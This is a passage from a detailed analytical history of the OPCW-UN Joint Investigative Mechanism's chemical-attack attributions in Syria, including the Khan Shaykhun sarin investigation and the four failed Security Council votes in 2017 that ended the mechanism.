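Investigators could not identify the attacker from the use of chlorine alone, because every side in the war could get it. The government told the JIM that Jabhat al-Nusra had captured a chlorine plant near Aleppo in 2012 with about 400 tonnes in stock. The JIM confirmed that someone had later moved containers from the plant, but found no information on where they went.

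The case against the Syrian forces rested on their control of the aircraft needed to drop the bombs. Experts estimated from pictures of remnants that the bombs weighed 350 to 400 kilograms. Small drones could not have carried them, and the investigators found nothing to support the theory that rebels had fired them from improvised cannons, which left helicopters. Rebels had captured the Taftanaz airbase and, according to the government, 15 helicopters there, nine of them working. But flying them would have required mechanics, spare parts and trained crews, and the army's air defences would very probably have detected or destroyed them. The panel found no evidence that any opposition group had flown a helicopter at the relevant times and places.

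In Talmenes both the government and the rebels accepted that chlorine had been used. The government blamed a rebel projectile fired from the ground, but the damage to a concrete-block building did not fit that account. The panel concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped the device. In Sarmin a device fell through the ventilation shaft of a house and killed all six members of the family living there. The damage indicated a heavy object falling from a great height, and videos showed refrigerant gas canisters inside the house and a purple substance on the floor. The government said its forces had not flown that day but offered no evidence, and the JIM had other sources that confirmed the flights witnesses described.

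For Marea, the panel relied more openly on elimination. About 50 artillery shells, several of them filled with sulphur mustard, hit the town from the east or south-east, where ISIL held the ground and was advancing. The panel concluded that only ISIL had the ability, motive and means for the attack. Its October report stated that ISIL had fired the shells.

Two of the unresolved cases show how much evidence the panel required before naming a perpetrator. Both sides agreed that chlorine was released in Kafr Zita on 11 April 2014, and up to 150 people may have been exposed to it. The government confirmed that it had bombed a house there at the time and said the house was a rebel bomb workshop and chlorine store. The panel still named nobody, because it could not confirm any of the five alleged impact sites. A week later the government bombed another house in the town, and a noxious green gas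 came out. The panel could not tell whether the bomb had contained chlorine or an ordinary bomb had hit chlorine on the ground.

In Al-Tamanah some witnesses described chlorine attacks and others said that no chemicals had ever been used. The panel also reported that people had altered some impact sites and apparently placed munition remnants at others, and that some videos showed different places or conventional explosions. In at least three cases witnesses described false chemical alarms, and in two they said that looters had emptied houses after the residents fled. Russia and Syria could use these passages to question opposition evidence in general. The passages are also a reason to trust the panel, because they show that it discarded evidence against the government that did not hold up.

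### Airbases and squadrons

Forensic results that arrived after August settled the Qmenas case. The panel's third report had established that a helicopter dropped something there, but not whether it contained explosives or chlorine. By October the panel had two witnesses who had been nearby and described a strong smell, irritated eyes and skin, and a feeling of suffocation. Patients from Qmenas had reached the Sarmin hospital on the evening of the incident with symptoms of chlorine exposure. Photographs and satellite images showed damaged vegetation around the crater, and a defence institute judged that the device had probably fallen from high altitude, possibly more than 1,000 metres. A helicopter at that height would have been within range of the army's radar.

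The fourth report also traced the Talmenes helicopter to the Hama airbase, and the two helicopters that bombed Qmenas and Sarmin to Humaymim, on the coast. Those two had left one after the other, and their pilots used call signs beginning with "Bravo". Russia began its air campaign from Humaymim about six months after those attacks. The panel named the squadrons stationed at the two bases but could not confirm who had commanded them, and it said that identifying individuals would take different investigative skills.

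The Syrian government could have settled much of this. It gave the JIM material on all nine cases and lists of equipment lost at captured bases, but it refused, citing national security, to describe its chain of command. It did not arrange meetings with the commanders of Hama and Humaymim, and instead sent two generals who did not go into detail. It also told the JIM that no flight plans existed for the operations in question. On 10 October 2016, however, it mentioned in comments on the third report that a Syrian national committee had reviewed flight plans for some of the areas under investigation. The panel asked which units had supplied these plans and received no answer.

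### The first renewal

The JIM's one-year mandate ended in September 2016, when it had finished investigating the three cases left open in August but had not yet reported on them. The Council granted a technical rollover through an exchange of letters, solely so that the panel could finish its fourth report. On 23 September the JIM closed its offices in The Hague and Damascus. On 31 October the Council extended the mandate again, to 18 November, to allow more time for negotiation, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2314 (2016)* (2016). Russia held the Council's presidency that month. The Russian news agency Interfax's *UN Security Council extends OPCW-UN Joint Mechanism's mandate* (2016) quotes Churkin as saying that Russia had "found it possible" to support the short extension.

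On the evening of 17 November, a day before the mandate would have lapsed, the Council voted unanimously for resolution 2319, which renewed the JIM for another year. Russia's delegate, Vladimir Safronkov, called the talks with the United States a "negotiation marathon". According to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2319 (2016), Security Council Extends Mandate of Mechanism* (2016), he expressed support in his speech, but was sceptical about the JIM's report and regretted that other countries had repeatedly blocked Russian initiatives.

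The JIM kept the same task, limited to Syria. The new text encouraged it to work with states in the region and with the Council's counter-terrorism and non-proliferation committees, particularly to identify chemical attacks by ISIL and Jabhat al-Nusra. China's delegate welcomed the attention to armed groups, while Ukraine's said this focus must not distract from the main mandate. The JIM would now report on its progress every 60 days instead of every 30. The Council also stressed that parties must provide requested information and witnesses, but gave the investigators no new means of obtaining them.

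Russia agreed to renew the JIM even though the JIM had blamed Assad's forces for three attacks. The additions on terrorism probably helped, and the findings had not yet had any consequences in the Council. France hoped that sanctions would come next. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, argued that the JIM was already deterring attacks, pointing to a fall in alleged attacks since it began work. The evidence for this was weak. The JIM had noted a decrease immediately after it started, but between December 2015 and August 2016 governments sent it 131 allegations of chemical weapons use, most of which nobody had yet investigated.

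The late renewal left the JIM without a working investigation. During the second rollover it had only a minimal staff in New York. After the vote it had to find money, refit the office in The Hague with secure equipment, recruit again and try to keep people who knew the earlier cases. In the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Fifth report* (2017), from February, Gamba expected the investigators to be ready by March, more than five months after the Hague office had closed. Her successor, Edmond Mulet of Guatemala, took over on 1 May, and the last member of his panel arrived on 15 June, with only five months of the new mandate left.

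Besides the delay, the JIM paused because it could not start a new case until the FFM had determined that an attack probably involved chemical weapons, and the FFM's latest report, on a separate incident, had reached no such conclusion. The investigators could have used the time to find out who ordered the four attacks already attributed, as Gamba had planned. But by June 2017, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Sixth report* (2017), the new panel had two more incidents to examine and little time, and decided to reopen the old cases only if new information arrived. Syria had still not answered the question about the flight plans.

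## February to October 2017: the Khan Shaykhun investigation and Russia's objections

In mid-December 2016, less than two months after the JIM finished attributing three chlorine attacks to Syrian forces, France and Britain circulated a draft resolution to punish those responsible. According to Security Council Report's *Draft Resolution Imposing Sanctions Regarding the Use and Production of Chemical Weapons* (2017), the draft listed eleven people and ten organisations. States would have had to freeze their assets, bar the eleven people from travelling, stop supplying arms and chemicals meant for weapons, and restrict helicopter sales to the Syrian government. A new committee could have added names. ISIL, which the JIM had blamed for the mustard attack at Marea, was already under UN sanctions.

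Russia answered in early January with a text that was not under Chapter VII and that emphasised chemical attacks by armed groups. The sponsors added some of Russia's wording to their draft but kept the sanctions. They then waited to learn what Donald Trump's new administration wanted, and by late February the United States had joined them as a sponsor. On 28 February Russia and China vetoed the draft, and Bolivia also voted against it.

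The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement in connection with the UN Security Council vote* (2017) claimed that the JIM's reports contained no reliable facts against Damascus or ISIL, and called the list of names arbitrary. The complaint about the list had some basis, because the JIM had identified squadrons and air bases but no individuals. The sponsors must have picked the eleven people on other evidence, and some Council members would have preferred to leave the names to the committee.

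China's ambassador, Liu Jieyi, argued that investigations were still under way and that it was too early for a final conclusion, according to *Russia, China veto UN resolution on Syria sanctions*, a report on the news site JusticeInfo. The JIM had already decided which side carried out the attacks, so his point was fair only about the individuals responsible, whom it still hoped to identify. Russia also warned that sanctions would damage the peace talks that had resumed in Geneva five days earlier. The sponsors answered that holding people to account need not undermine a political process. The vetoes did not change the JIM's mandate, but they prevented UN sanctions over its findings against Syria's government.

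### The attack, the missile strike and the April veto

Early on 4 April 2017, five weeks after the vote, sarin poisoned hundreds of people in Khan Shaykhun, a town of about 16,000 on the motorway between Damascus and Aleppo. The FFM later identified about 100 dead and at least 200 others who survived acute exposure. Jabhat al-Nusra and its allies were the main force in the town. Two weeks earlier they had begun an offensive that brought them within a few kilometres of the city of Hama. By 3 April the Syrian army had reportedly won back most of the lost ground. The United States, Britain and France blamed a government air strike. Syria denied using chemical weapons and accused the armed groups.

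In the early hours of 7 April, American warships fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the air base from which the United States said a Syrian bomber had taken off. No international body had yet investigated the Khan Shaykhun attack. The Charter allows force without the Council's authorisation only in self-defence. *Chemical Weapons in Syria and UN Security Council*, a commentary on a law blog, cites an article by the lawyer Marko Milanovic that called the strike "clearly illegal". Russia could now argue that the Americans had punished Syria before anyone had examined the evidence.

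On 12 April Russia vetoed a draft resolution that the same three Western members had proposed. Bolivia also voted against it, while China, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained. Under the draft, the Council would have condemned the reported attack and emphasised Syria's duty to give investigators immediate access to any site. The Council would also have asked Syria for information such as flight plans, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Vetoes UN Probe on Syria Gas Attack* (2017).

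Russia's deputy ambassador, Safronkov, objected that the sponsors had named a culprit before a proper investigation. He wanted the OPCW to send an international mission to Khan Shaykhun and Shayrat. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Condemning Chemical Weapons Use in Syria*, Britain's ambassador, Matthew Rycroft, called this position "confused", since Russia had asked for an investigation and then vetoed a text supporting one. Bolivia complained that the sponsors had shut some members out of the negotiations. Other elected members shared that frustration, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2017).

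The investigation went ahead despite the veto, because the FFM and the JIM already had mandates and resolution 2235 already obliged Syria to cooperate with the JIM. In August, Syria gave the JIM records of flights from Shayrat on the day of the attack. The veto denied the sponsors a condemnation and a way to press Syria harder, but The Moscow Times' headline overstated its effect.

### From eight scenarios to one

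The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) could start investigating Khan Shaykhun only after the FFM's final report reached the Council on 30 June, almost three months after the attack. Its *Seventh report* (2017), published on 26 October, covered Khan Shaykhun and a smaller attack at Umm Hawsh. For the two cases, investigators reviewed 2,554 files from the FFM and interviewed more than 30 further victims and witnesses, 17 of them about Khan Shaykhun. Forensic institutes analysed more than 250 photographs and videos to check their authenticity and find out when and where they were taken. Twelve governments supplied information. JIM staff went to Damascus in August and September and to Shayrat in October, and the JIM's head, Edmond Mulet, later told the Council that Syria had cooperated fully.

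The panel began its Khan Shaykhun investigation with eight possible explanations, including those that governments had put forward, and pursued three in depth: that an aircraft had dropped a sarin bomb, that someone had set off a device on the ground to stage an attack and blame the Syrian government, or that a conventional air strike had hit a store of toxic chemicals.

The third explanation was inconsistent with the reported timing of the air strike and with Syria's own samples. The government had said publicly in April that its aircraft bombed the town with conventional weapons between 11:30 and noon, at least four and a half hours after the sarin release, which the panel put between 06:30 and 07:00. One alleged ammunition depot on the eastern edge of town appeared to be a medical post of the White Helmets, a rescue organisation in opposition areas, and victims had gone there for treatment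 that morning. Witnesses also mentioned a house that an armed group had used to store ammunition and barrels. An air-dropped bomb had probably damaged it, but samples the Syrian government took there contained no trace of sarin.

The FFM's samples from a crater in a road in the north of the town contained sarin. Either a bomb or a staged explosion could have made the crater. Satellite images showed no crater there on 3 April, and a witness photographed and filmed it between 08:04 and 09:17 the next morning. It was about a metre and a half wide and half a metre deep, with a twisted piece of metal sticking out. The JIM consulted three specialist institutes and two experts, who worked from such pictures and concluded that the most likely cause was a heavy object travelling at high speed, such as an aerial bomb with a liquid filling and a small explosive charge.

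Syria had submitted an analysis based on a scenario in which someone placed an explosive of up to 10 kilograms on the road with a 25-litre container of sarin. The JIM's experts thought such a blast would have done far more damage to the surroundings, but the plates of a metal cabinet only a few metres from the crater had no significant holes. Theodore Postol, one of the analysts who had questioned the rocket evidence from Ghouta, had argued in April that someone had laid explosives on top of a sarin-filled pipe. The JIM's experts judged that the metal came from a bomb 30 to 50 centimetres across, much wider than the pipe he described, and that the metal lay too deep for a surface explosion. One institute still would not rule out another cause.

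The panel's argument about the sarin that reportedly remained at the crater ten days later was weaker. Syria took the remaining sarin as a sign of a badly planned ground explosion, and the panel took it as a sign of a large bomb. But by the JIM's figures, a bomb might have left less sarin on the ground than Syria's container held. The comparison therefore depends on how much of the container's sarin an explosion would have scattered into the air, and the panel gave no figure for that.

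The evidence placed aircraft within a few kilometres of Khan Shaykhun but not conclusively over it. Two witnesses had filmed plumes of smoke over the town from different angles between 06:42 and 06:52, and forensic analysts heard an aircraft on both recordings. None of the four plumes rose from the crater, so the videos are evidence of an air raid at about the time of the sarin attack but do not show the sarin bomb. France and the United States said that a Syrian Su-22 had flown over the town at 06:37 and 06:46. Syria's logbooks recorded two missions at about that time, but against targets roughly 8 and 18 kilometres away.

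One of the pilots told the JIM that he had come no closer than 7 to 9 kilometres to Khan Shaykhun. The JIM could not interview the other pilot, who the government said had later been shot down and was missing. Another flight map obtained by the JIM showed an aircraft coming within about 5 kilometres of the town. A weapons expert advised that a bomb released at those distances could hit the town, depending on altitude, speed and flight path.

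The best evidence against the Syrian government was a laboratory comparison. In 2014, before Syria's declared stockpile was destroyed, the OPCW kept samples of a main ingredient of the country's sarin. The JIM had five of these compared with the material from Khan Shaykhun, and the impurities matched. The FFM had received its Khan Shaykhun samples from both non-governmental organisations and the Syrian government, and Mulet said that both sets contained these impurities. The panel added that the match identified the source of the ingredient but not who released the sarin.

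Taking all this together, the panel was "confident" that Syria was responsible. As in 2016, it claimed only "sufficient" evidence, its lowest level.

### What the panel could not establish

At the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017), on 7 November, Mulet compared the case to a puzzle with some pieces still missing. The JIM had not established with certainty the aircraft's type or the base it came from. The United States had based its missile strike on the claim that a Su-22 from Shayrat had attacked the town. After six months of further work, the panel reported that it had "no specific information confirming whether or not" this had happened.

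The panel also named no commander, pilot or unit. It could not verify the number of casualties or determine how much sarin the attackers had released, and it did not rule out the use of chlorine as well. Witnesses disagreed on whether the local air-raid warning network had issued an alert that morning. One witness said that explosions woke them at about 07:00 and that no aircraft flew until about 11:00, which would fit a staged attack. Mulet told the Council that the JIM had otherwise found nothing at all to prove staging.

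The evidence for Umm Hawsh, a village north-east of Aleppo, was simpler. In September 2016 two women there developed severe blisters after cleaning a house that a mortar shell had hit, and the FFM confirmed that they had been exposed to sulphur mustard. The shells had a range of one or two kilometres and had come from the east or south-east, the direction from which ISIL was attacking. The only other forces within range were the US-backed, Kurdish-led forces holding the village. The panel found ISIL responsible.

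Russia rejected this finding too, although its own military had collected evidence of the attack. In a letter of 31 October, the Russian Federation (2017) called the reasoning "dilettantish". It claimed the panel blamed ISIL only because nobody had evidence of other groups using mustard before, and left out the direction of the shells and ISIL's positions. Russia's objection to a finding against ISIL, which suited it, is some evidence that it was doing more than defending Syria. But the JIM had used the same approach in both cases, and Russia could not easily have accepted the finding on Umm Hawsh while calling the approach worthless for Khan Shaykhun.

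### Nobody visited the town

Russia's main complaint was that the investigators had not gone to Khan Shaykhun. Safronkov said a court would find it absurd if investigators had never seen the crime scene. The panel answered that Jabhat al-Nusra controlled the town, that the UN's security advisers had warned of shelling and repeated air strikes, and that a visit could endanger people who had cooperated. The crater had also been disturbed and later filled with concrete.

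Safronkov replied that the UN's security department had already agreed on access with the groups in control, and that an opposition leader, Riad Hijab, had given written assurances. Mulet said the department had advised that negotiated access would still carry some risk. He conceded that a visit might have been useful.

This was a real weakness, but most of the harm came from not visiting in the first weeks, when the FFM might still have found an open crater and perhaps the missing tail of the bomb. A visit could have recovered much less by the time the JIM took up the case. Pictures from the morning of the attack partly make up for this, because they show the crater before anyone had much time to alter it. The UN's human rights commission of inquiry on Syria, which investigated separately, also concluded in September 2017 that a Syrian aircraft had dropped the sarin bomb. It had no access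 to the site either, so its agreement with the JIM does not make up for the missing visit.

### Who had handled the evidence

The panel had no chain of custody, meaning a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, for the metal fragments from the crater. Unidentified people had collected them, and the panel accepted that the missing record reduced their value. Russia objected that the panel had still relied on photographs of the fragments, and that nobody had considered whether someone had brought them from elsewhere. The first objection is sound, particularly for a filler cap that the panel linked to Syrian chemical bombs using information from a source it did not name. The second is wrong. One of the JIM's experts considered whether someone had dug the crater and planted the objects, and rejected the idea because of the objects' depth, the cracks in the road and the absence of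 tool marks.

Poor handling also affected at least one medical sample. A patient's blood tested negative for sarin while the urine tested positive for a substance that sarin leaves behind, a combination that medical experts called impossible. The panel attributed it to contamination during sampling. But other medical evidence did not depend on local groups, since FFM staff had attended autopsies and collected samples in a neighbouring country. Poor custody also does not easily explain the match with Syria's stockpile. An opposition forger would have had to contaminate the site with sarin containing the right impurities, because the government's samples showed them as well.

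### No samples from Shayrat

When JIM staff visited the air base in October, they checked logbooks, interviewed personnel and photographed munitions, but took no samples. The panel reasoned that investigators were unlikely to find traces of a single chemical bomb on a base of about 10 square kilometres without knowing where to look. Russia replied that the investigators did know where to look, because Syria had declared its former chemical weapons store at the base to the OPCW. Three OPCW experts were on the visit, and Russia said the necessary equipment was in Damascus.

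Russia's letter misreported the JIM's reason for not taking samples as a shortage of experts and equipment, which appears nowhere in the panel's explanation. Russia still had a good practical point, because sampling a few likely places would have taken little effort and a positive result would have been powerful evidence. A negative result would have proved almost nothing, because the government had controlled the base for the six months since the attack and could have cleaned it. The JIM gave up a chance to strengthen its case against Syria, but the missing samples probably could not have cleared the government.

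### The hospital records

The JIM received the medical records of 247 patients. Five hospitals recorded admitting 57 patients at 06:00, 06:20 or 06:40, which the investigators counted as before the attack. According to the records, 42 patients were also at a hospital 30 kilometres away by 07:00, and ten were at one 125 kilometres away. Russia argued that clerks might get one or two times wrong but not nearly a quarter of them, and that the errors came from a carelessly staged incident.

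Two details weaken Russia's version. The panel estimated that the sarin was released between 06:30 and 07:00, so an admission at 06:40 was improbably quick but not necessarily earlier than the attack. Russia also wrote that some patients had reached the hospital 125 kilometres away before the incident, but their recorded arrival time was 07:00, the end of the panel's estimate. That time is still a discrepancy, because they could not have travelled so far in half an hour, but it does not place their arrival before the attack.

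The JIM's worst failure was its handling of the hospital records. The panel wrote that it "did not investigate those discrepancies" and could not tell whether they came from staging or from chaotic conditions. Russia wrongly said that the JIM had assumed poor record-keeping was to blame. Mulet told the Council that the JIM had "scrutinized" the irregularities, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's statement. Investigators could at least have asked the hospitals how and when staff filled in the times.

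The two medical experts the JIM consulted found the rescue and treatment broadly consistent with sarin poisoning on that scale. The panel acknowledged that some oddities might reflect attempts to make the attack look worse for the media. One of its arguments for a bomb relied on the number of people poisoned, and would be weaker if that number was inflated, but inflation would not explain the sarin or the crater.

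### Whether the conclusion survives

On 7 November, Safronkov raised a technical objection that was more serious than most of those in Russia's letter. He said the tracking data showed the Su-22 flying parallel to the town, so an unguided bomb would have had to leave the aircraft almost sideways to land where the crater was. The panel had only its expert's opinion that a hit was possible under some conditions, and it did not publish a calculation for the recorded route. Kazakhstan's delegate found the conclusion about the air force "not thoroughly convincing" and cited the report's paragraphs on this point, among others. If the aircraft kept to that route, the panel's account of the bombing is doubtful. But the JIM could not be sure that it had identified the right aircraft, and Syria gave it contradictory accounts, first that its planes had bombed the town around noon and then that none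 had attacked it that day.

Russia responded to the laboratory match by arguing that any capable state could have copied the Syrian recipe, which Syria had described to the OPCW in 2013. Syria's ambassador, Ja'afari, suggested that the Americans might have kept some of the chemicals they were meant to destroy aboard the *Cape Ray*. Mulet had already said in his opening briefing that the impurities would be very difficult to reproduce, even with knowledge of the exact composition, and that the ingredient indicated production in a chemical plant. Neither Russia nor Syria offered evidence of a copy or a theft.

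Some of the other objections carried less weight. Russia asked why the pupils of children in photographs were wide when sarin narrows them, and the panel did not answer this in its report. Atropine, the standard antidote, widens the pupils and may explain this. Ja'afari counted 32 uses of "likely" and "unlikely" and took them as proof of weakness, although investigators who express doubt are usually more reliable than those who do not. He also asked why a winning army would risk using sarin. Mulet said the panel had chosen not to speculate about motives.

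If the government was not responsible, someone else must have obtained sarin with the same impurities as Syria's stock and, within the same half hour as an air raid, made a crater that experts mistook for the impact of a bomb. The weaknesses in the JIM's work leave this possible but don't make it likely. Syrian government responsibility remains by far the best explanation, and "sufficient" was a fair description of the evidence. The panel had less evidence for any particular aircraft or air base and was right not to attribute the attack to one.

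Ethiopia's ambassador, Tekeda Alemu, took a similar view of the evidence but wanted the investigators to do more work. He told the Council that nobody could throw the findings "out the window", but that they were not definitive. He mistook a remark about comparing earlier sarin attacks for an admission that the Khan Shaykhun match itself needed further study. Both he and Kazakhstan's delegate concluded that the Council should renew the JIM's mandate, which was due to end on 16 November. Safronkov, who had pointed to many of the same gaps, said that without comprehensive changes the JIM "cannot continue to work in this way".

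## October and November 2017: four failed votes end the Joint Investigative Mechanism

Between 24 October and 17 November 2017 the Council voted on four drafts that would each have extended the JIM's mandate, and all four failed. Russia vetoed three of them. It was the only permanent member to vote against those three, while China abstained and Bolivia, an elected member, voted against. Russia and China had written the other draft, which received only four votes in favour.

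| Date | Draft | Extension | Vote | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Oct | United States (S/2017/884) | 12 months | 11–2–2 | Bolivia, Russia | China, Kazakhstan | Vetoed by Russia |
| 16 Nov | United States and six others (S/2017/962) | 12 months | 11–2–2 | Bolivia, Russia | China, Egypt | Vetoed by Russia |
| 16 Nov | Russia and China, tabled by Bolivia (S/2017/968) | 12 months | 4–7–4 | Britain, France, Italy, Sweden, Ukraine, United States, Uruguay | Egypt, Ethiopia, Japan, Senegal | Too few votes |
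| 17 Nov | Japan (S/2017/970) | 30 days | 12–2–1 | Bolivia, Russia | China | Vetoed by Russia |

The third draft resolution failed because it received only four votes in favour, as the official record, the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2017), states. The UN's press summary of that day, *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*, wrongly attributes the defeat to a permanent member's negative vote. Three permanent members did vote no, but the draft had too few votes to pass in any case.

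### Report first or renewal first

The United States called the first vote two days before the JIM was due to report on Khan Shaykhun and more than three weeks before the mandate ended. Its draft would have extended the mandate for a year without endorsing any of the JIM's findings. Vassily Nebenzia, who had become Russia's ambassador that summer after Churkin's death, moved to adjourn the meeting until 7 November. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, he said the proper order was the report, then a discussion, then the extension, and accused the Americans of putting "the cart before the horse". His motion failed, with four votes in favour, eight against and three abstentions, and Russia then vetoed the draft.

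Nebenzia's proposal to review the report before voting on renewal was not unreasonable. Governments normally look at a body's work before extending it, and the Council had done so in 2016, when it renewed the JIM four weeks after the panel's fourth report. A meeting on 7 November would still have left ten days for talks. Nebenzia also pointed out that the veto did not stop the investigators from finishing their report, and said Russia would accept clear evidence of guilt.

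Supporters of an early vote argued that the JIM had lost months of work and many experienced staff because the 2016 renewal came late. Uruguay's ambassador, Elbio Rosselli, said the people who worked there needed to know whether they would have jobs in a month. Nebenzia replied that sympathy for the staff should not concern the Council. Britain's ambassador, Rycroft, made the more fundamental objection that linking the mandate to the report was itself politicisation. A permanent member that can read a finding before voting on renewal can punish the investigators by closing their body, which gives them a reason to soften what they write.

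In October, however, the JIM had almost finished its report on Khan Shaykhun, so an early renewal would have protected later findings more than that one. The United States had bombed Shayrat in April on the assumption that Syria was guilty, and few diplomats can have expected the JIM to clear Assad. Syria's ambassador, Ja'afari, later alleged that a British expert had taken the report's exact wording around the missions in New York before the JIM submitted it, but he gave the Council no proof.

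The votes of the undecided members suggest that voting before the JIM's report came out made renewal easier for some governments. Ethiopia voted yes in October but warned that its vote should not be taken as approval of a report it had not seen. Egypt also voted yes, then abstained on the American draft in November because the sponsors had by then tied renewal to the JIM's reports. But Russia vetoed renewal both before and after the report came out.

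China and Kazakhstan abstained in October. China's delegate, Wu Haitao, said that for the sake of unity, the Council should have held the further consultations some members wanted. Kazakhstan's ambassador, Kairat Umarov, fully endorsed the JIM's work but thought that taking sides that day would not produce a solution.

### The two competing drafts

On 2 November, a week after the JIM blamed Syria for the attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States and Russia circulated rival drafts. Security Council Report's *Syria* (2017) describes how both changed over the next two weeks. The first American draft would have renewed the JIM for 24 months and declared its evidence on Khan Shaykhun and Umm Hawsh "sufficient, credible and reliable". After several rounds of talks, the sponsors cut the renewal to 12 months and dropped that judgement. The Council would also only take note of the JIM's reports,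 rather than express "grave concern" at them. Russia's first draft would have renewed the JIM for six months, and its second, on 14 November, for a year.

The table compares the versions that came to a vote. The American entries come from the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2017), and the Russian entries come from the UN's summary, Security Council Report and Nebenzia's account of his text.

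| Subject | American draft | Russian-Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| The JIM's reports | Take note of them, "in particular" the seventh report's conclusions | State only that the Council had considered them; re-examine the 2016 finding on Sarmin |
| Khan Shaykhun and Shayrat | Note Syria's suggestion of visits, and that the JIM had already been to Shayrat | Request that the JIM send teams to both |
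| Decision to visit a site | Left to the investigators, if they judge it justified and safe | Work at the actual sites, following the practice of the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| No safe access | Encourage the JIM to tell the Council | Tell the Council at once; hold the results until a full investigation is possible |
| Standard of evidence | Keep the levels the JIM set in 2016 | Regret the lack of site visits and of a full chain of custody, as casting doubt on the conclusions |
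| Armed groups | Encourage the JIM to exchange information with UN counter-terrorism bodies | Collect information on their use of chemical weapons and report on it every three months |
| Syria's conduct | Call on all parties to cooperate and to pause fighting where investigators need access | Welcome Syria's "full and profound cooperation" |

Nebenzia dismissed the American concessions as cosmetic, but they were enough to win over Ethiopia, whose ambassador thanked the United States for its flexibility about the seventh report. One concession, the line about informing the Council when a site was unsafe, came from Russia's draft. Nebenzia was largely right about the JIM's working methods, however. The panel would still have chosen which sites to visit and could still have named a party on "sufficient" evidence. The sponsors gave way on how the Council would describe the JIM's past work. They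 conceded little about how it would work in future, and saw this as protecting its independence.

The most consequential part of the Russian draft was the instruction to hold results. Nebenzia explained that where investigators could not work on the ground, the JIM should keep its own results and the FFM's remote findings until a full investigation became possible. This appears to mean that the JIM could not have named anyone in the meantime. The JIM had never visited the scene of an attack that it attributed, so this rule, applied from the start, would have prevented all six of its attributions, including the two against ISIL. It would also have let whoever made a site dangerous delay the finding. Investigators stayed away from Khan Shaykhun partly because of air strikes, and Syria and its ally Russia were the main forces bombing that part of the country.

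Russia's demands for a visit to Khan Shaykhun and samples from Shayrat were easier to defend. Nebenzia also argued for looking again at Sarmin because he thought it incredible that a barrel bomb dropped from a great height had fallen into a ventilation shaft of about its own width, and he said the JIM itself had called this unlikely. But the JIM had also relied on other evidence for its finding on Sarmin.

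Nebenzia said the aim was to set clear rules without affecting the investigators' independence. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said the draft would let Russia or any other member micromanage the JIM.

Russia never opened its draft to negotiation. It had the text printed in final form, ready for a vote, although it knew most members would not accept it. According to Security Council Report, some members doubted how serious Russia was about keeping the JIM. Nebenzia objected that his experts had met the Americans at least three times, but those talks were about the American draft. At least a couple of the elected members tried to produce a text of their own. Some feared that a third draft would undermine the talks on the American one, and neither the United States nor Russia supported the compromise proposals.

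### 16 November: the order of voting

The meeting on 16 November began with an argument over which draft should come first. Under rule 32 of the Council's rules of procedure, drafts have precedence in the order members submit them, which put Russia's ahead. Nebenzia wanted his draft to come second, arguing that precedence was a privilege a sponsor could decline and that the Americans had been the first to ask for a vote. Haley insisted on the rule. The Council rejected Russia's request by seven votes to three, with five abstentions, and Russia withdrew its draft.

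Neither side said openly what it stood to gain from the voting order. If the Russian text was voted on second, members would probably have had to consider it just after a veto, as the last chance to save the JIM. If it was voted on first and failed, the meeting would have ended with the veto.

Russia still got the voting order it wanted. Bolivia's ambassador, Sacha Llorentty Solíz, had stated his support for the Russian-Chinese draft at the start of the meeting. After Russia vetoed the American text, he used that statement to invoke rule 35, which lets a member that has seconded a withdrawn draft require a vote on it. Haley accused Bolivia of trying to "pull one over" on the Council. Llorentty Solíz answered that he would not apologise for using the rules.

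Bolivia, China, Kazakhstan and Russia voted for the Russian draft. Kazakhstan was the only member to support both drafts that day. China said the American text contained positive provisions but did not fully meet some members' concerns about working methods, while the Russian text included specific measures to improve those methods. China had co-sponsored the Russian draft, and abstaining on the American one let it side with Russia on the substance without itself voting to close the JIM.

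### 17 November: Japan's thirty days

Ethiopia's ambassador, Alemu, told the meeting on 16 November that one day was left to save the JIM and that he hoped for a technical rollover. Japan proposed one that would have extended the mandate by 30 days. Its draft also asked the Secretary-General, together with the OPCW's Director-General, to submit proposals within 20 days on the JIM's structure and methodology, reflecting the views of Council members. Twelve members voted for the draft, including Egypt, which had abstained on both drafts the day before, but Russia vetoed it.

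Haley said that language in Japan's draft was virtually the same as language in Russia's. This was true of the request to the Secretary-General, since both drafts gave him 20 days to recommend improvements and committed the Council to considering them promptly. But Japan's short draft omitted Russia's main demands, leaving the talks to settle the instruction to return to Khan Shaykhun, the criticism of the JIM's past work and the rule on withholding results.

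According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017), Nebenzia said he had warned members that he could not support a brief extension and that the JIM's fundamental flaws had to be corrected before any renewal. Bolivia expected everyone to repeat the same arguments a month later. China's delegate thought the vote would not help with the chemical weapons issue or the political process because members were so divided.

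Russia's veto of the 30-day extension is the strongest evidence against its claim that it wanted to preserve the JIM. In October 2016 it had supported a short extension so that talks could continue. A year later, a similar extension would have started the review of methods that Russia said it wanted, without committing Russia to accept the Khan Shaykhun finding. The JIM was also unlikely to complete another case in 30 days. Russia may have believed it would lose leverage if the mandate continued on the old terms. Western governments had similarly refused a plain extension of the observer mission in 2012. But using the deadline this way makes sense only if Russia was prepared to see the JIM close.

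### Who was to blame

The United States said Russia had decided on its veto from the beginning and negotiated for show. Nebenzia partly confirmed this, telling the Council that Russia had said from the outset it would not allow the American draft to pass because the draft entrenched the JIM's errors. Rycroft went further, saying Russian experts had made clear in the negotiations that they would not accept any investigation that blamed Syria. His claim is hard to check because the talks were private, and Russia had agreed to renew the JIM in 2016 even after it blamed Syrian forces for three attacks.

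Haley also overstated her case when she said Russia found flaws in the JIM only when it blamed Syria, since Russia had rejected the finding against ISIL at Umm Hawsh as well. A better explanation of the change since 2016 is that the findings had become more damaging. Western governments had tried to use the first findings to impose sanctions, and the new report supported the accusation behind an American missile strike.

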